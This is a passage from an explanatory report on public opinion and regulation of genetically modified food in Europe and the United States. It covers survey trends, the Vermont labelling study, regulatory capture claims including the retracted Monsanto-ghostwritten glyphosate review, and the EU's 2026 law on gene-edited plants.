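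| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

In 1996 GM food had majority support in eight of the fifteen countries. By 1999 support had fallen in thirteen of them, by 28 percentage points in Greece and by 15 in Britain and France. It held steady in Denmark and rose slightly in Austria, where it had been lowest.

Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, counted as opponents people who considered GM food useless, risky and morally unacceptable and did not want it encouraged. Among people with a settled view, the share of opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. The 1999 figure ranged from 25% in the Netherlands to 81% in Greece, with Spain at 30% and Austria at 70%.

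These percentages exaggerate the rise in opposition, because by 1999 more than half of all respondents had no settled view under Gaskell's definition. As a share of everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Much of the change was therefore lost support rather than conversion to firm opposition.

Comparisons over the whole period are rougher, because interviewers changed how they described GM food. In 1999 they mentioned food with more protein, a longer shelf life or a different taste. In 2010 they mentioned plants that resist disease, grow faster or make better food.

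### Mad cow disease

Many explanations of the European reaction begin with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which spread through British herds in the 1980s through feed made from the remains of infected animals. Ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in people. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, and officials who had been wrong about beef now vouched for GM food.

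BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarises the policy scholar Julia Moore's argument that much of Europe's resistance came from a loss of confidence in science after "events that have no direct link to genetic engineering". According to Just Food, Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel argued that BSE opened a "political window" for opponents of new food technology and that nothing similar had happened in the United States.

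BSE is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most Britons with an opinion still supported GM food in the autumn 1996 Eurobarometer, months after the British announcement. Britain also had by far the most BSE cases, yet in 1999 Greeks and Austrians, whose countries had not yet found a case in their own herds, were much more hostile to GM food than Britons were. BSE probably made people readier to doubt official assurances. Campaigns and supermarket withdrawals then directed that doubt at GM food in the following years, and people in Gaskell's British focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food.

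### Trust rose while support fell

*Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared Europe and the United States using opinion surveys from 1996 and 1997 and press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. It explained the difference partly by Americans' greater confidence in the agencies that regulated the technology. This fits the idea that BSE damaged trust in European regulators in particular. But a comparison made at one moment cannot show whether distrust caused the opposition or whether people who disliked GM food came to distrust the officials who approved it.

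Later European surveys allow a better test, because trust recovered. Interviewers asked whether various groups were doing a good job for society in their work on biotechnology. The European Commission's 2010 report gives each group a score, which is the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no, again leaving out people with no opinion. The score for national governments rose from 22 in 1999 to 46 in 2010. For the EU as a lawmaker, it rose from 48 in 2002 to 56 in 2010, after a dip in 2005. For the biotechnology industry, it rose from minus 12 to 50.

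Between 1999 and 2010, support for GM food fell in all fifteen older member states except Britain. If distrust of regulators had been the main obstacle, support should have recovered along with trust. The twelve countries that joined the EU during this period affect the average trust scores, but trust in industry rose in all fifteen older members.

Strict rules may have helped restore trust in regulators. The EU set up EFSA in 2002 and tightened its GM laws in 2003, partly to repair the damage from BSE. But trust in the companies rose much more than trust in the governments that regulated them, so the new laws were probably not the only cause. Memories of BSE were also fading.

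### Few Europeans now name GM food as a worry

More recent surveys suggest that GM food has become a minor concern. For EFSA's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), interviewers asked 26,370 people across the EU in March and April 2025 what worried them most about food. Only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology, while 28% mentioned chemical contaminants.

Interviewers then read out fifteen topics and asked people to choose, from those they had heard of, up to five that concerned them most. A quarter chose GM ingredients, which ranked ninth, behind topics including pesticide residues (39%), microplastics (33%) and food poisoning (32%). In Bulgaria it came first, with 43%. Only 9% chose new biotechnology such as genome editing, but just 37% had heard of it.

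About 70% of Europeans also trust their national authorities and the EU institutions for information about food risks. People who distrust the EU institutions are only slightly more likely to pick GM ingredients as a concern (29%) than people who trust those institutions (24%).

These figures fit the reassurance hypothesis, but they don't show that Europeans now accept GM food. Europeans hardly ever see a GM label in a shop, because retailers avoid selling food that needs one, and products from animals raised on GM feed don't need one. People may be calm because the rules have kept GM food out of sight, and no one knows how they would react if it appeared on the shelves. The figures also rank worries rather than measure support, and someone who would refuse GM food may still worry more about pesticides.

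Greater familiarity might not help either. In the 2010 survey, people who had discussed or looked up GM food were more uneasy about it than people who had never heard of it. The pattern was reversed for nanotechnology.

### American opinion under lighter rules

Lighter regulation did not make Americans confident in GM food. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults said it was generally unsafe to eat and 37% said it was safe. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 27% of Europeans with an opinion agreed that it was safe for their health and their family's. The surveys differ in year and wording, but the gap in opinion is much smaller than the gap in how much GM food the two food supplies contain.

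Americans were calm about genetically modified crops at first partly because they knew little about them. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology*, a review of polls from the time, concluded in 2000 that most consumers were probably unaware how many biotech products were already in use. Labels were not compulsory, so few people had reason to notice these products.

Companies that avoided GM ingredients began to advertise this. The best-known voluntary label, the Non-GMO Project's butterfly seal, reached shops in 2010 and spread to tens of thousands of products. Its success shows that many shoppers wanted to avoid GM food, or at least that food companies thought they did, even though regulators had not singled out GM food as dangerous.

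Americans also told pollsters that they wanted compulsory labels. *Willingness to Pay for Enhanced Mandatory Labelling of Genetically Modified Soybean Oil* cites polls in which 90% or more were in favour. But Californians narrowly voted down a labelling proposal in 2012, and voters in other states also rejected similar proposals. People readily agree with a pollster that more information would be good, whether or not they feel strongly about it.

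Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014 without a public vote, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Later that month, President Barack Obama signed a federal law that overrode it and required the US Department of Agriculture to write a national standard. The department's 2018 standard, compulsory from 2022, introduced the word "bioengineered" on packages (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025, *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*). Companies could disclose by text, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The standard exempted refined ingredients in which tests find no modified genetic material, such as much soybean oil, whereas the EU requires a label on that oil.

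### The Vermont experiment

Vermont's brief law created a natural experiment, because only Vermonters saw mandatory labels. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) used this difference to test whether labels alarm people. The labels stated only that a food was produced, or partially produced, with genetic engineering. They stayed on many packages for months after the federal law ended the requirement.

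The study combined 2,755 telephone interviews in Vermont with 5,116 online responses from the rest of the country, from three periods before the labels and two after. Vermonters rated their opposition to GM organisms in the food supply from 1 to 5. The national sample rated its concern about GM food as a health hazard, also from 1 to 5. The different questions make the levels hard to compare, but each stayed the same over time, so the researchers could compare the changes. This method is called difference-in-differences:

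effect = (change in Vermont) − (change in the rest of the country)

Average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.237 points, from 3.854 before the labels to 3.617 after them. Elsewhere, it rose by 0.044 points, from 3.229 to 3.273. The estimated effect of the labels is the difference between these changes, −0.281 points. The estimate hardly changed when Kolodinsky and Lusk adjusted for age, education, income, politics and other characteristics.

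The study became known for a larger figure, a 19% fall in opposition. That figure comes from a model that includes a separate trend for Vermont. Opposition there had been rising before the labels, so the estimated effect of −0.594 points is measured against the level it would have reached if the rise had continued. The simple estimate of −0.281 points is a fall of about 7%.

The averages for each survey give more reason for caution.

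| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The gap jumped just before the labels arrived, dropped sharply soon afterwards, and by March 2017 was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. The labels may have reassured people for a while, with the effect fading as labelled packages disappeared. Or the debate over the coming law may have increased opposition in early 2016, which then faded on its own. Because the experiment included only one state, anything else that changed opinion in Vermont that year would look like an effect of the labels.

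The study is much better evidence against the fear that labels cause alarm. Opposition was no higher after the labels appeared than before, whichever surveys one compares. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, but they could not test this with their data. Lusk also suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers who see the label on a brand they trust may conclude the ingredients are fine.

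A GM label can reassure people about the technology in general and still lose a product some customers. Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019), in *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, asked over 1,300 people to choose among strawberries, apples and potatoes. When some of the produce carried a GM label, demand for unlabelled produce rose, probably because people took the missing label to mean "not GM". In another experiment, *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students chose much the same foods with or without the labels, even when they believed GM organisms were dangerous. European retailers who expected labels to reduce sales had a reason to drop GM ingredients instead of labelling them, so most Europeans never had the experience that Vermonters had.

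### Why people accepted the medical uses

Europeans who rejected GM food accepted the same techniques in medicine. Among people with a settled view in Gaskell's 1999 survey, 13% opposed putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, compared with 53% who opposed GM food. Opposition to genetic tests for inherited disease was 8%.

Among people with a settled view, 47% saw a risk in these medicines but still considered them useful and wanted them encouraged. Only 25% took that position on GM food. Insulin keeps diabetics alive, whereas herbicide-tolerant soybeans save farmers work and give shoppers a product that looks and tastes the same as before. Gaskell concluded that people need to see a use for a technology before they will tolerate its risks.

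The medical comparison also counts against a simple version of the danger-signal hypothesis. Medicines need approval before sale on both sides of the Atlantic, and patients do not usually take this as a sign that the medicines are dangerous. In 2010, 64% of Europeans approved of gene therapy, which treats inherited disease by altering a patient's genes. Most of them (52% of all respondents) approved only if strict laws regulated it. These answers show that people want strict laws, but not whether having them would reassure people.

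Benefit explains only part of the difference. Patients choose to take a medicine on a doctor's advice, while many Europeans felt that unlabelled GM food had given them no choice. The 2010 survey also asked about adding a gene to apple trees so that they resist disease and need less pesticide. When the gene came from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, 33% supported the idea, not far above the 27% who supported GM food in general. When it came from a wild apple, support rose to 55%, although the benefit was the same. Many people evidently cared about how natural the change seemed. Even among supporters of GM food in 1999, half agreed that it threatened the natural order.

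In the 2010 data, whether people thought GM food was safe predicted their support better than whether they saw a benefit in it. But someone who dislikes a product may judge it both useless and unsafe, so we cannot tell from the statistics which belief came first. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) questioned the common assumption that people oppose GM food simply because they misjudge its risks, and that accurate information from a trusted source would correct this. In Europe, trust in the sources rose but support did not, which supports their doubt.

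### The order of events

The EU had required prior consent for GM crops since 1990, and in 1996 most people with an opinion in eight member states still supported GM food. The law alone had therefore not frightened them, though many had probably never heard of it. It also did not keep support from falling when the controversy began.

Most of the stricter rules came after opposition had started to grow. The EU adopted its main labelling and traceability laws in 2003, so they cannot have caused the fall in support between 1996 and 1999. The moratorium's effect is harder to judge, because the five governments behind it declared their blockade only a few months before the 1999 survey. The declaration may have added to public alarm, but the governments were also responding to existing alarm.

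The later changes in support fit neither hypothesis well. Between 1999 and 2002, with the moratorium in force, support rose in eight of the fifteen countries and fell in six. Between 2002 and 2005, it fell in thirteen. The new labelling laws took effect in that second period and may have alarmed people, but the EU also began approving GM products again, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

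Differences between countries are no easier to interpret. In 2010 support was generally lowest in countries that had banned GM crops and higher where farmers grew them, although Hungary and Romania were exceptions. The European Commission's report suggests a link between private attitudes and public policy, but either could have influenced the other. Austrians were already the most sceptical in 1996, before their government first banned a GM maize in 1997. In Germany, support had dropped to 22% by 2005. The government banned the planting of MON810 maize in 2009, and a year later support was still 22%.

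Governments tend to write strict rules where voters are already worried. Countries with strict rules would therefore have more worried citizens even if the rules had no effect on opinion. To measure the effect, researchers would need places that adopted strict rules for reasons unrelated to public opinion, and a record of opinion before and after. Vermont comes closest, but its law covered only labels and its legislators were responding to public demand.

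## Who shaped the rules: industry, its rivals or the public?

Seed companies, pesticide makers, farmers and food retailers, as well as voters, stood to gain or lose from the rules on GM crops. Both American and European policy have drawn accusations of regulatory capture. Critics of American policy say that Monsanto wrote it, while critics of European policy say that public concern is a pretext for protecting farmers and chemical companies.

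### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve a private interest instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

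Companies sometimes want strict rules. Stigler noted that an industry may ask the state to keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes, as butter producers tried to do with margarine. Loose American rules and strict European ones could therefore both result from regulatory capture by different industries.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a high standard for showing that an industry has captured a regulator. They want evidence showing what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. People often use the word "capture" more loosely, for any rule that a company likes. But lobbying is legal and often fails, and a regulator who agrees with a company may simply have read the evidence the same way. Job moves and private meetings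 show only that an industry had an opportunity to influence policy.

### How American companies got the rules they wanted

In late 1986 four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George H. W. Bush and asked for federal regulation of genetically engineered products. The company had no GM crop on the market yet and wanted government oversight to reassure the public. Kurt Eichenwald, Gina Kolata and Melody Petersen reported the visit in the New York Times in January 2001, in an article that called the industry's control over its own regulation "astonishing". Vogel (2003) quotes that description in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*. Henry Miller, a former head of biotechnology at the FDA, told the reporters that the agencies had done what big agribusiness asked. Miller thought the resulting rules too strict, and has argued that large companies welcomed them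 because smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

The White House had already published the Coordinated Framework that June, so the visit cannot explain the basic design of the American system. Lynch and Vogel's *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (2001) describes how officials arrived at it. The White House science office and the Department of Agriculture wanted to promote the industry and regulate only its products, while the EPA wanted new procedures for assessing GM organisms. In 1984 the White House suggested putting a cabinet council on economic affairs in charge instead of the EPA, and the working group that drafted the framework met in private. Companies got much of what they wanted, but the government already saw biotechnology as a promising new industry. Companies were also not the only source of pressure for light rules. In the 1990s agricultural scientists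 and their supporters in Congress held up the EPA's proposed rules for plants that make their own pesticides.

Critics most often point to Michael Taylor, a lawyer who began his career at the FDA. He spent the 1980s at King & Spalding, a law firm whose clients included Monsanto, and returned to the FDA in July 1991 as deputy commissioner for policy. Ten months later the agency issued its policy on GM foods. Taylor moved to the Department of Agriculture in 1994, later became a vice president of Monsanto, and went back to the FDA in 2009.

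Taylor's career meant that Monsanto had a sympathetic official at the FDA at the right moment, but it does not show how he used his position. The FDA was already working on GM foods when he arrived. In 1994 congressional investigators examined his part in the approval of Monsanto's growth hormone for cows and found no conflicting financial interest. The same year, at the Department of Agriculture, he made it illegal to sell raw minced beef contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, over the meat industry's objections.

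The FDA's internal memos are better evidence of who shaped the rules than an official's career is. They became public after a campaign group, the Alliance for Bio-Integrity, sued the agency in 1998. In January 1992 Linda Kahl, an FDA official, wrote that the agency was trying to "fit a square peg into a round hole" by treating genetic engineering and traditional breeding as the same, although its technical experts believed that they led to different risks. Louis Pribyl, an FDA microbiologist, complained that a draft seemed very pro-industry in its treatment of unintended effects. The head of the agency's veterinary centre thought that GM animal feed raised its own safety concerns.

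A federal court upheld the policy in 2000. The FDA argued that the plaintiffs had picked a few comments out of a 44,000-page record, and that the final text had addressed them. Kahl later defended the finished policy in print with other FDA officials. But the court asked only whether the FDA had a reasonable basis for its decision, and a policy can pass that test even if lobbying influenced it.

Politics clearly tilted the FDA's policy towards industry. Vice President Dan Quayle announced it in May 1992 as part of a drive to relieve industry of unnecessary regulation. This was an elected government openly favouring an industry, which is different from an industry quietly taking over an agency. It is also hard to show that the policy harmed the public, since no one has found an illness caused by the foods. The best argument for capture is that the FDA gave up a compulsory review before sale,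 which would have given it the power to demand data and added little burden for companies, since nearly all of them consulted the agency anyway.

Critics also object that the FDA relies on tests that companies run or pay for. EFSA does the same, so this reliance cannot explain why the two systems diverged.

### The glyphosate review

The best-documented case of hidden influence concerns glyphosate, the herbicide that most GM crops tolerate. In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of it by three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. The review concluded that glyphosate did people no harm beyond eye irritation, and regulators and researchers cited it for decades as an independent summary.

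In 2017 lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancers made internal Monsanto emails public. In one from 2015, a company toxicologist proposed that Monsanto staff write a new paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

Exposure had little effect at first. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found that most citations of the review still carried no caveat after 2017, according to a passage quoted by Nestle (2025), a nutrition scholar. Kaurov then asked the journal to retract the review, as New Zealand's Science Media Centre notes in *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, and the journal did so in late 2025. The retraction notice, excerpted by Nestle (2026), cites possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto and uncertainty about which parts its employees wrote. The editor also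 objected that the conclusions rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies were available, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against the pesticide industry, but it quotes the journal's own notice.

Monsanto's intention and actions are beyond serious doubt, but their effect on regulation is harder to establish because pesticide regulators also receive the full studies behind such reviews. An EPA spokesman told The New Lede, for *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), that the agency was reviewing more than 6,000 studies and would not rely on the retracted one in its new assessment. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert,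 Abdollahi and colleagues, several of whom work for companies or consultancies, say they want the journal to reverse the retraction. The retraction removes a source that many people wrongly took for independent support for glyphosate's safety, but it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer.

European regulators also had trouble staying independent of industry. In a 2019 report for members of the European Parliament, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden examined the German assessment on which the EU had based its renewal of glyphosate's approval. They found that about half the text evaluating published health studies came from the manufacturers' application without attribution. The German agency replied that regulators routinely adopt an applicant's wording once they have checked it and agree.

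### Conflicts of interest at EFSA

Within a decade of EFSA's founding, critics accused it of being too close to industry. In 2008 Suzy Renckens, who had led the staff supporting EFSA's panel on GM organisms, left to work for Syngenta, which develops GM crops. The European Ombudsman later criticised EFSA for failing to examine the potential conflict of interest thoroughly. In 2010 campaigners pointed out that Diána Bánáti, who chaired EFSA's management board, also sat on the board of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded by food and chemical companies. She gave up her seat on the institute's board, but in May 2012 she left EFSA to run the institute's European branch.

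That October the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management, published an audit of four agencies, including EFSA. It concluded that none of them managed conflicts of interest adequately, although EFSA and the medicines agency had more developed rules than the other two. The audit did not examine whether any conflict had changed a scientific opinion. EFSA has since tightened its rules more than once.

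EFSA's opinions on GM crops have nearly all been favourable. Capture by seed companies could explain this, but the scientific evidence explains it at least as well, since the EU's own publicly funded research reached similar conclusions about safety. Even if seed companies did capture EFSA, they gained little on European farms. Pioneer, for example, received a favourable opinion on maize 1507 in 2005 but has never received permission to plant it. Capture of EFSA by seed companies cannot explain why Europe grows so few GM crops, and if private interests were responsible, they were other ones.

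### Did European producers gain from keeping GM crops out?

Several economists believe that Europe's pesticide makers helped shape its rules on GM crops. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) builds on earlier work by Graff, Hochman and Zilberman and treats regulation as the result of pressure from groups of unequal strength. Crops that resist insects reduce the demand for insecticide. The paper reports that, around 2000, sales of farm chemicals had fallen by about 10% as farmers spent the money on GM seed instead. Many of the chemical companies that lost sales were European, while most of the companies selling the new seed were American. On this view, Europe's pesticide makers had the same motive to hold back GM seed that Stigler saw in butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine.

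For farmers, the argument rests on prices. Jackson and Anderson (2005), in *What's behind GM food trade disputes?*, used a model of the world economy to estimate who gained from the moratorium. They assumed that GM varieties raised productivity by 7.5% in maize and similar grains and by 6% in oilseeds, and that farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina adopted them. They compared different European responses. The table gives the annual effects relative to a world without GM crops.

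| European response | Real income of EU farm households | EU economy as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Allow imports, grow no GM crops | −0.03% | +$267 million |
| Ban imports, grow no GM crops | +0.74% | −$3,145 million |
| Allow imports and grow GM crops | −0.05% | +$406 million |

In the model, adopting GM crops does not help European farmers, because higher world output lowers their prices by more than the new seed lowers their costs. An import ban raises prices inside the EU, so farmers gain while the economy as a whole loses. That loss excludes any value consumers place on avoiding GM food. Anderson, Damania and Jackson reach a similar conclusion with a model of lobbying, in which farmers who face stronger foreign competition can have a reason to ask for stricter standards.

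The model's weak point is that it shuts out all grain and oilseeds from the three countries, which the EU never did. In Jackson and Anderson's own trade figures, Argentina's share of EU maize imports from outside the bloc rose from 18% in 1995–97 to 72% in 1999–2001, and the United States still supplied 42% of soybean imports. Prices therefore cannot have risen as much as they do in the model, and any gain to farmers was probably much smaller. Jackson and Anderson conclude only that farmers "would not be unhappy with current policies", whether or not the farmers had much to do with making them.

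Lynch and Vogel looked for signs that producers had asked for the restrictions and found very few. Europe grew most of its own maize and hardly any soybeans, so a ban would have done little to protect its growers, and livestock farmers would have had to pay more for feed. France, the member state most attentive to its farmers, had been among the strongest supporters of the technology. Its main farmers' union and its seed industry backed insect-resistant maize in 1996. In Britain, too, large farming interests wanted GM seed.

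The pesticide argument has a similar problem. European companies that sold pesticides, such as Novartis, AgrEvo, Rhône-Poulenc and Zeneca, were also developing GM crops. According to Lynch and Vogel, Europe's biotechnology companies wanted the lightest possible rules from the start and opposed compulsory labels. A company in both businesses might privately have welcomed a delay, but these companies are known to have lobbied for approval.

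Organic farmers were the producers who campaigned openly against GM crops, for commercial as well as principled reasons. EU law bars GM organisms from organic farming, so an organic grower can lose the higher price paid for certified crops if pollen blows in from a neighbour's GM field. A non-GM guarantee also became a selling point for organic food. But organic farms covered only a few per cent of EU farmland in the late 1990s, and organic farmers had far too little influence to outweigh the main farm unions and the seed companies without support from outside farming.

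Public opposition to GM crops had a similar success in the United States. In December 1997 the Department of Agriculture proposed national organic standards that left open the use of GM crops. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and the final standards of 2000 excluded GM crops. American officials could respond to the public on GM crops when enough people wrote in, but few people wrote in about the crops themselves. In August 1999 only a third of Americans knew that shops sold GM food, according to a survey cited by Lynch and Vogel.

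### The campaigns of 1997 to 1999

European governments came under much more public pressure. Vogel sees the fight over GM crops as part of a wider change in European politics since the mid-1980s, and gives three reasons for it. One is a run of regulatory failures, the most famous of which was mad cow disease. French officials let haemophiliacs receive blood contaminated with HIV, and courts later convicted senior medical officials. French governments also left asbestos largely unrestricted until 1996, although it was killing about 2,000 people a year. In 1999 dioxin in Belgian food helped bring down the Belgian government. After such scandals, ministers had more to fear from approving a dangerous product than from blocking a safe one.

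Vogel's second reason is that support for strict rules spread from Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands to Britain, France and Italy, which used to resist them. The third is the EU itself. New treaties gave more power to the European Parliament, where environmental and consumer groups had influence. The single market meant that a dispute in one country soon reached all the others, and campaigners who failed in one country could try another.

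Vogel's account is too sweeping as a general description of Europe and America, because Wiener and Rogers found no overall shift when they compared a wider range of risks. It is better at explaining why GM campaigns had so many opportunities in Europe.

The campaigns began when the first American GM soybeans arrived in 1996. Monsanto had not labelled them, and European retailers asked American exporters to keep them separate. In early 1997 Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned a GM maize that the Commission had just approved. That April about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

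In France, the Green party entered government in June 1997 and its leader, Dominique Voynet, became environment minister. That November the government nonetheless allowed farmers to plant GM maize and froze only GM rapeseed and beet, which can spread their genes to wild relatives. According to *GMO Case in France* (2014), Voynet said that scientists, doctors and environmentalists agreed that maize posed no risk. She later withheld her signature from two GM products that had already passed the EU procedure.

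Shops moved faster than governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, stopped using GM ingredients in its own products from May 1998. Nearly all the leading British supermarkets followed, according to *Are our hands tied?*, an article in the campaigning magazine The Ecologist. Monsanto spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France in 1998. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM food rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it. In December 1999, Friends of the Earth reported that the staff canteen at Monsanto's British offices avoided GM food.

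The supermarkets' actions are strong evidence for the influence of public opinion, because no law required them. Tony Blair's government supported GM crops, and the soybeans were legal to sell. Retailers acted because they were afraid of losing customers, and they had no obvious reason to protect European farmers or pesticide makers.

The decisive political step came in June 1999, when Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals. Only France and Italy had Green ministers at the time, so the Greens helped but were not essential. The voting rules mattered more, because an approval needed 62 of the member states' 87 votes and the five governments held 30, enough to block it. The Commission could still have approved crops if the member states deadlocked, but it chose not to override the five governments. Seven other governments declared that they would take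 a strictly precautionary approach, which left only Britain, Ireland and Portugal outside both declarations.

A decline in protest is not by itself a sign that a movement succeeded. British protests declined after 1999 as the government retreated from commercial planting, according to Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come*. New Zealand's protests also collapsed, but after campaigners had failed to make a moratorium permanent.

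### Campaigners and the producers who did not resist

The order of events supports the campaigners' account. Petitions, national bans and supermarket withdrawals came before the blockade, and organised business mostly opposed it. If pesticide makers had been behind the policy, Germany, home to BASF and Bayer, would probably have led the five governments. It did not join them, whereas Greece and Luxembourg, which had no comparable companies, did. Supporters of the protectionist account infer what producers did from what they stood to gain, and have not found the lobbying that would confirm it.

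The winners were a minority of the public. Firm opponents made up only 24% of Europeans in Gaskell's 1999 survey, and the groups that organised them were small. These groups succeeded because they could put pressure on supermarkets, which feared for their brands, and on national governments, a few of which could block action by the whole EU.

Producers' interests may still explain why the policy lasted. Farmers who had little to gain from GM seed and faced less competition from American maize had no strong reason to fight the restrictions once they existed. Jackson and Anderson also make this more modest claim, which is consistent with the evidence that campaigners started the process.

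Animal feed is a test of how far public pressure could go when European farmers had a lot to lose. Livestock farmers depended on imported soybeans, and the EU kept that trade open throughout the moratorium. The 2003 labelling laws did not cover meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed, and in February 2007 Greenpeace delivered a million signatures to the Commission asking for labels on these products. The campaigners had defeated Monsanto and the European seed companies, but these labels would have hurt European farmers, and the EU did not change the law.

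## Could either system correct itself when gene editing arrived?

In 1992, two years after the EU adopted its first law on releasing GM organisms, the European consumer federation said regulators could ease the procedures once they had gathered experience. The EU eased approval for the sale of some genetically altered plants only in 2026, after gene editing had made its old law hard to enforce. The United States reformed its rules sooner, but a court struck down its main reform in 2024 and restored much older rules.

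### Plants that inspectors cannot tell apart

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) traces its best-known tool, CRISPR, to a 2012 description by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna. CRISPR uses a guide molecule that matches the target DNA to lead an enzyme there. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the plant cell repairs the break. The repair often removes or adds a few nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, which can switch a gene off. Breeders often insert the genes for the cutting tool into the plant and later remove them by crossing, so the finished plant may contain no foreign DNA.

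Laboratories usually detect a GM crop by finding its inserted DNA, which is how StarLink maize was found in taco shells. An edited plant may differ from its parent by a single nucleotide, and the same change can arise by chance in a field. A laboratory that knows which change to look for can find it but cannot tell whether editing caused it.

A dispute in 2020 shows the difficulty. Researchers with funding from Greenpeace and others published a test for a herbicide-tolerant rapeseed from the American company Cibus, which many people thought was the first gene-edited crop on the market. Official European laboratories replied that the test could detect the mutation but not what had caused it. Cibus then said the mutation had arisen by chance in plant cells its scientists were growing in the laboratory.

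A process-based law can still work without a laboratory test for gene editing. Organic labels, for example, rely on inspected records, since no laboratory can prove that a carrot is organic. But records help only where sellers keep them, and many exporting countries do not require separate records for edited plants.

### From the 2018 ruling to the 2026 law

The EU's 2001 directive exempted plants bred by deliberately causing mutations (mutagenesis). A French small farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight other groups argued that this exemption should not cover new methods. The French court hearing their case referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (case C-528/16). An adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Michal Bobek, suggested that the exemption did cover new methods. On 25 July 2018 the judges instead limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety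 record, reasoning that newer ones might carry risks similar to those of adding foreign genes.

The ruling had a firm basis in the directive, whose preamble refers to a long safety record. Oddly, though, it meant that a breeder could irradiate seeds and cause many random mutations without GM approval, but needed a full dossier to make just one of those changes deliberately.

In November 2019 the member states asked the Commission for a study, which it delivered on 29 April 2021. The study concluded that the GM laws were not fit for plants with small targeted changes, or for plants with added genes from species they could already cross with. In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for both groups, which the EU calls plants from new genomic techniques (NGTs). The Parliament adopted its position in early 2024, but the member states argued for another year before negotiations could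 start. The two sides reached a deal in December 2025. The Council of member states approved it by qualified majority on 21 April 2026, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026).

The Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. Its resolution, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (European Parliament, 2026), records formal objections from the Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments, which thought the law infringed on matters for national governments. According to the European Commission, the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, applies from 17 July 2028. That is almost exactly ten years after the ruling.

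### The test for category 1

The new law divides edited plants into two categories. Plants in category 1 are exempt from the GM rules because breeders could in principle have produced them conventionally. The exact test is in an annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

Each targeted mutation may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, or delete any number. A plant may have no more than three such mutations in any one stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. Mutations in the non-coding parts of a gene, or in the DNA that controls it, do not count towards this limit.

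A developer may insert an unbroken DNA sequence of any length from the breeders' gene pool (the plant's own species and any other it can cross with), or replace some of the plant's DNA with such a sequence. They may also flip or move a piece of the plant's own DNA. None of these changes may interrupt an existing gene unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.

A limit on the total covers both kinds of change:

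maximum number of changes = 20 × number of genome copies in the plant

Maize has two copies of its genome, so it may have up to 40 changes, while bread wheat has six and may have up to 120. The Commission originally proposed a limit of 20 for any plant.

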